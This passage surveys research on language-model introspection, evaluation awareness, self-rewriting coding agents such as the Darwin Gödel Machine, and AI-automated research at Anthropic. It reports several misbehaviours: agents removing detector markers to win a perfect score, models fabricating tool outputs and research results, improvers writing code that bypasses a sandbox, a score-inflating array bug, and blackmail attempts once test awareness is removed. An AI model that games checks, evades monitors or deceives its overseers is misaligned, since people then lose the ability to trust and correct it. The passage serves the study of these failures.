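An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues makes this explanation less likely, at least for their own task. According to Singh and colleagues, the researchers trained models to use randomly chosen weights for the features in a classification problem. When choosing a flat, for instance, a model might have to give rent three times as much weight as distance. The models then reported these weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from text written before the experiment. But they may have stored this information about themselves during training rather than monitored their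 decisions as they made them.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that a very small change to a network is enough to produce this kind of self-description. The change, a "rank-1 adapter", can shift the activations it modifies only along a single line. Adding one fixed vector to the activations could also recover the full behavioural effect. The same change may therefore make a model both act in a certain way and say that it does, without the model examining its behaviour. The representations were specific to each type of behaviour, so the study found no general mechanism for self-knowledge.

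### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey tested models' reports of their internal states by changing those states directly. One can obtain a vector for "bread", for example, by recording a model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Adding this vector to the activations in another conversation makes the model represent bread, even if nobody has mentioned bread.

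Lindsey told Claude that researchers might insert "thoughts" in this way and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent model in the study, detected and correctly identified the concept in about 20% of trials when the vector was inserted at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting something before it named the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. In 100 trials without an inserted vector, it never claimed to detect one.

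Lindsey also checked some simpler explanations:

- The vectors might have made Claude more likely to say "yes" to anything. But they didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no".
- Claude might have claimed to detect a thought so that it could mention bread. But when the prompt let it name any concept it liked after answering "no", the detection rate was still 18%.
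- Any disturbance might have worked. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have an effect, and even then Claude noticed only 9 out of 100.

The result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

In a related experiment, Lindsey gave Claude an unrelated sentence and wrote "bread" as Claude's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey inserted the "bread" vector at a point before the reply, Claude often accepted the word as its own. Inserting the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on a record of its earlier state as well as on the text.

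Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, found a moderate detection rate with no false positives across a range of prompts. They traced detection to many parts of the network working together and found that the ability arises in post-training. Detection improved by about 50% when they weakened the model's tendency to refuse requests, and by about 75% when they added a vector trained to improve it, so tests with normal prompts may underestimate what models can detect.

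Results from open models are less favourable. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that these models could notice that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept, and often made up a common, concrete one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the detection in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, but giving the models a document explaining introspection raised Qwen's accuracy and reduced Llama's from 75.2% to 37.9%.

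Singh and colleagues then asked what the models were detecting. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama and Qwen models that could tell trials with inserted vectors from normal trials often reported an inserted thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

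This is a good objection to the claim that a model recognises changes to its activations as changes to its activations. It doesn't show that the reports are independent of those activations, because the inserted vector was the only difference between trials in Lindsey's experiment. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test Lindsey's version of Claude, which in another experiment could repeat a sentence correctly and also name a concept inserted while it processed that sentence. Passing their three-way test would not be enough to meet their stricter standard, because a model could learn to recognise the typical effect of each kind of interference without representing its own state.

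### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model is able to report. They used a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂h(final layer, later token) / ∂h(this layer, this token),

where h is an activation and "later token" includes the current one. The fraction measures how a small change in one activation affects another. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects that depend on one particular context. If we multiply an activation by J and then apply the network's usual final step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, we get a list of words that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

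Each word has its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", the word appeared in the lens. When the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby".

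This alone doesn't show that the J-space has a special role in reports, so the researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers then scaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the inside part brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

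Lindsey's question about inserted thoughts produced similar results. Attention heads are the components that carry information between tokens. In the layers where the J-space operates, switching off 1% of these heads, selected because they carry J-space content, reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads caused no such fall.

The same directions are also used in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude must identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5.

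Other tasks don't depend on the J-space in this way. After Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude must have had the correct information somewhere, but its report did not use that information.

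A self-report can therefore be sincere and causally depend on an internal state, yet miss much of what determines the model's behaviour. As Smith observed, a self-description relies on processes it doesn't describe. According to Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally when researchers blocked its J-space, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

Post-training also changes what appears in the J-space. While the model is still reading a user's message, the lens shows the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety. When Claude plays another character, the lens shows its responses marked as fictional. This is some evidence that the assistant character affects the network's processing as well as its choice of words.

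The link between the J-space and a model's reports is partly built in, because Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens to find things a model might say. The results on reasoning are more informative because they did not design the lens to predict them. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one token to express. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

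Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. In an invited commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) ask *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and their experiments concern only what a model can report and use.

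### Reasons that stated reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text always accurately described the process behind the answer, people could read it to find out why a model did something.

Language models' explanations of their own behavior are often wrong. *Latent Introspection* cites a 2023 study in which models made up explanations for answers that misleading features of the prompt had caused. For example, if the correct answer to every sample question in a prompt is "A", a model may prefer "A" for the next question too, but justify it with an argument about the subject. Lindsey notes that models can also misdescribe how they do calculations. When Claude accepted "bread" as its own word, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much like Brooks's split-brain patients.

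Gurnee and colleagues describe cases where the lens showed something that the text left out. In one, a tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but Claude's answer didn't mention the results and reported research progress that it had invented. In another, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and moved towards inserting one and presenting it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" and "fake" before the model had written any word suggesting deception. The researchers selected these examples, and a list of words can be interpreted in different ways, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often such omissions happen.

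Leaving out a step isn't always misleading. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, but the model wrote only the answer. The omission matters when knowing the missing step would change a reader's view of the answer, as with the fabricated search results.

Training can make a model's statements and behaviour more consistent. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new ethical concepts from its J-space largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that a model uses some of the same representations to explain itself and to act, though any particular explanation may still be incomplete.

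### When a model knows that it is being tested

Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation where it could do harm. The results are useful only if they predict what the model would do in a real one.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study on reducing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, models often became more aware of being evaluated, which can reduce visible scheming without changing their aims.

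A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, b its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and c its rate in the others. The test then measures

a × b + (1 − a) × c.

People want to know something closer to how often a model misbehaves when it takes the situation to be real. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 50% to 90%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls to a fifth of its previous value, even if the model misbehaves just as often when it takes the situation to be real. Developers could mistake this for an improvement in the model.

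Gurnee and colleagues tried to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested. In their test, Claude has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. In 180 runs, Claude never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from Claude's activations. In 180 new runs, Claude called the situation a test only 3% of the time and attempted blackmail 13 times (about 7%).

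This is good evidence that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail, although removing these words may also have affected the model in other ways. In about 52 of the original runs, Claude didn't write that it was in a test. At the same 7% rate of blackmail, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, but there were none. This may be because Claude had recognised the test in some of them without saying so. If so, counting written remarks would underestimate a model's awareness.

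Testers can use the lens to detect some of this unstated awareness, but only for concepts the lens can represent. They can also make the situation more realistic or, as in this experiment, compare a model's behaviour with and without signs of awareness. The original result still had some value as evidence about real situations, because Claude refused to blackmail the executive in the large majority of the altered runs, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

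## Programs that rewrite their own code, 2023 to 2026

Language models often describe themselves inaccurately, but a program built around one can still improve its own code if it can test the result. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile, but from 2023 researchers used tests instead of proofs.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why it was impractical to prove that a change to a program's code would help. Even a tool that programmers would find useful, such as code search, may not help a program that relies on a language model, because its effect depends on the model's training and the task. Nobody has axioms for deducing how a model will respond to a new tool, but it is fairly easy to add the tool and test the result.

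The new method is a loop:

1. A language model reads the program's code, often with a record of a task the program failed.
2. It proposes a change.
3. It writes the change into a copy of the program.
4. The new program attempts a benchmark, a set of problems whose answers a computer can check.
5. The system keeps or discards the new program, then starts again.

Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because nobody has to assume that the new program's reasoning is sound. But a good result on 200 problems is only evidence about similar problems, and doesn't help much in predicting how the program will change itself ten rewrites later.

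### An improver that works on itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to a short program called an improver. The improver takes a scoring function u, a solution s (a piece of code) and a language model L. It asks the model for several better versions of s, scores them with u and returns the best one, I(u, s, L).

An improver is also a piece of code, so it can be the solution that needs improving. It then needs a score of its own, which Zelikman and colleagues defined as the average score of the solutions it returns on a set of tasks. If we call this score û, each improver produces the next one:

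Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(û, Iₜ, L).

Iₜ appears twice on the right, once as the program that runs and once as the text it works on. Like the program G in Turing's halting proof, it receives its own code as input, so it doesn't need Kleene's recursion theorem to obtain that code.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that shows whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd, but some labels are wrong. The solution must predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score rose over the first few rounds. With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, it fell, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. The loop therefore works only if the model proposes good enough changes. A change can also improve an improver's puzzle results while making it worse at improving itself.

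One of the improvers written with GPT-4 also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. Its score was 75.1%, up from 21.2%, on finding values that satisfy a logical formula, but only 22.1%, up from 20.6%, on assigning facilities to locations.

Testing also rewarded unwanted changes. The scoring code for the bit puzzle divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings. One rewritten program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape and received an accuracy of over 1,000%. This can happen when the predictions form a column instead of a row, because the numerical library then compares every prediction with every label. With 100 test strings, random guesses would match in about 5,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, for a score of about 5,000%.

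In another test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver, which was supposed to run code only inside a sandbox, a restricted environment. About 0.42% of the versions contained text that appeared to bypass the sandbox. Adding an explicit warning didn't lower the rate, which was 0.46% with the warning. Where comments in the programs mentioned the change, the reason given was efficiency or something similar.

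Zelikman and colleagues did not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed. The improver was only a scaffold, the code that controls when a model is called and how its answers are used.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues used a more capable scaffold, a coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The first version had just two tools, and its editing tool could only replace a whole file. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of every working agent descended from this one. In each round it does the following:

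1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's model o1 reads the parent's code and the log of a failed task, and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a benchmark.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

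1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The DGM thus spends most of its effort on good agents but occasionally returns to a poor one. This paid off, since the ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

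The agents could change their prompts, tools and working methods, but not the language model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues also kept the step in which o1 suggests improvements separate from the agents' own code.

The DGM ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. On SWE-bench the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting an agent replace part of a file instead of all of it, or having it try a task several times and using a model to choose the best attempt.

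### How much of the gain came from self-modification?

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with one feature removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
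| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the fourth row, the version most relevant to self-reference, the first agent edits all the others and never becomes a better editor. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points that the full DGM gained on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without any agent rewriting itself, and removing the archive reduced the gain far more than removing self-modification did.

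The remaining 11 points are some evidence that better agents make better changes. However, a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed editor cost about $10,000 for the same number of rounds. A larger budget might have helped the fixed editor, although Zhang and colleagues report that its progress slowed early.

The best agent's score is also likely to be slightly too high, because the DGM picks it by its score on a sample of tasks, which partly reflects luck. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the sample but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

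Some of the improvements worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. But the best Polyglot agent scored 36.8% with the same model, barely more than the first agent's 35.6%.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it hadn't, and invented the tool's output. In one log it wrote that six tests had passed, though it had run none.

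To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent received up to 2 points per task for avoiding imitation and using real tools.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes because it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector found no markers in the model's text, but the model could still invent results. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, so the loop would have favored the agent that cheated.

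EURISKO had a similar problem when one of its heuristics assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries, and Lenat responded by protecting some of the code. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the detector from the agents, and found that the agents cheated more often when it wasn't hidden. But the detector relied on a log that the agents' own code produced, so the agents could still change the evidence it used.

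### Successors

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses a weakness in how the DGM chooses parents. An agent with a high score may have worse descendants than one with a mediocre score, so the new system judges an agent by how all its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system must estimate the value from the descendants it has tested, so the theorem doesn't restore the original guarantee.

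*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes how an agent decides what to edit. A DGM agent works from one failed attempt at one task. The new system also compares an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, which makes it easier to tell a general weakness from a chance failure.

Among the successors listed in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues scored highest, with 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues' system scored 56.7% on the same 60 tasks. These systems used different language models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better methods of self-modification.

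Some systems let the program change more of the loop than the DGM does. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) gives the older Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents as examples. In both, the program can also change the procedure it uses to make changes.

### What refers to what

The DGM is self-referential in a narrow sense. The normal version creates a child agent by running the parent on its own code. The version with a fixed editor runs the first agent on the parent's code instead. Both versions use the same instructions, which describe the code as that of "the coding agent", not as "your code". An agent can follow them without believing that the code is its own, because the loop supplies the right code.

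The agent edits a copy of itself rather than the code it is running. The original stays in the archive, so the family of agents changes over time rather than any single agent. A Gödel machine, by contrast, could overwrite the program that was making the change.

Most of these agents' ability comes from the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the DGM doesn't change those. Zhang and colleagues hoped that later versions would rewrite their own training code, but did not try this because training a model is expensive. The agent also doesn't need to understand why a change works. Each proposal from o1 comes with a reason, but the benchmark measures only the result, so a change made for a bad reason can be kept if it raises the score.

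Any computation done by a program that rewrites its own code could also be done by some fixed program. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that, given the same models and other resources, a fixed program could simulate the DGM's entire history by treating the changing code as data. The practical benefit of self-modification is finding better programs sooner.

### AI that works on AI research

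AI companies use language models to help build new ones, so their models can contribute to changes in weights as well as scaffolds. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which rates research and development tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts under close direction, but none of the work reached AL5.

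*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. The index is therefore partly Claude's assessment of its own contribution, and an error both copies share would not show up as a disagreement between them.

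The index measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the non-profit research group METR published a higher estimate after more than two months of access to Anthropic's data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this share very uncertain.

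METR's estimate is the best outside evidence so far, but other researchers can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The test results may also exaggerate real progress, because they come from tasks that are easy to check.

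Some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. This is compatible with a much smaller overall effect. If AI speeds up a share p of the work k times and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. With p = 0.5 and k = 12, the result is only about 1.8. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has met this limit in practice, with people's review of the code becoming the slowest step.

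### An organisation that revises its models

Anthropic's use of Claude to build the next Claude differs from a program like the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), in which an agent edits its own code and an automatic test determines which agents are kept. Anthropic employees set goals and supervise the work, and when METR visited, they still used the models mainly as assistants. A Claude agent that repairs training code changes a future model, not its own weights, and it can make the repair without information about which model the code is for.

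The company as a whole revises the system it uses, which can speed up progress whether or not any single model represents itself. Even at AL5, a model would usually be building its successor, which is how Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. The model would need to be good at building models, but not necessarily at describing itself.

People can also notice when a change improves a score for the wrong reason, as Zhang and colleagues did when an agent removed its markers. That becomes harder as the amount of work grows. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic therefore relies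 on automatic monitoring to choose what people review. Mint reports that the system that reviews agents' completed work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.
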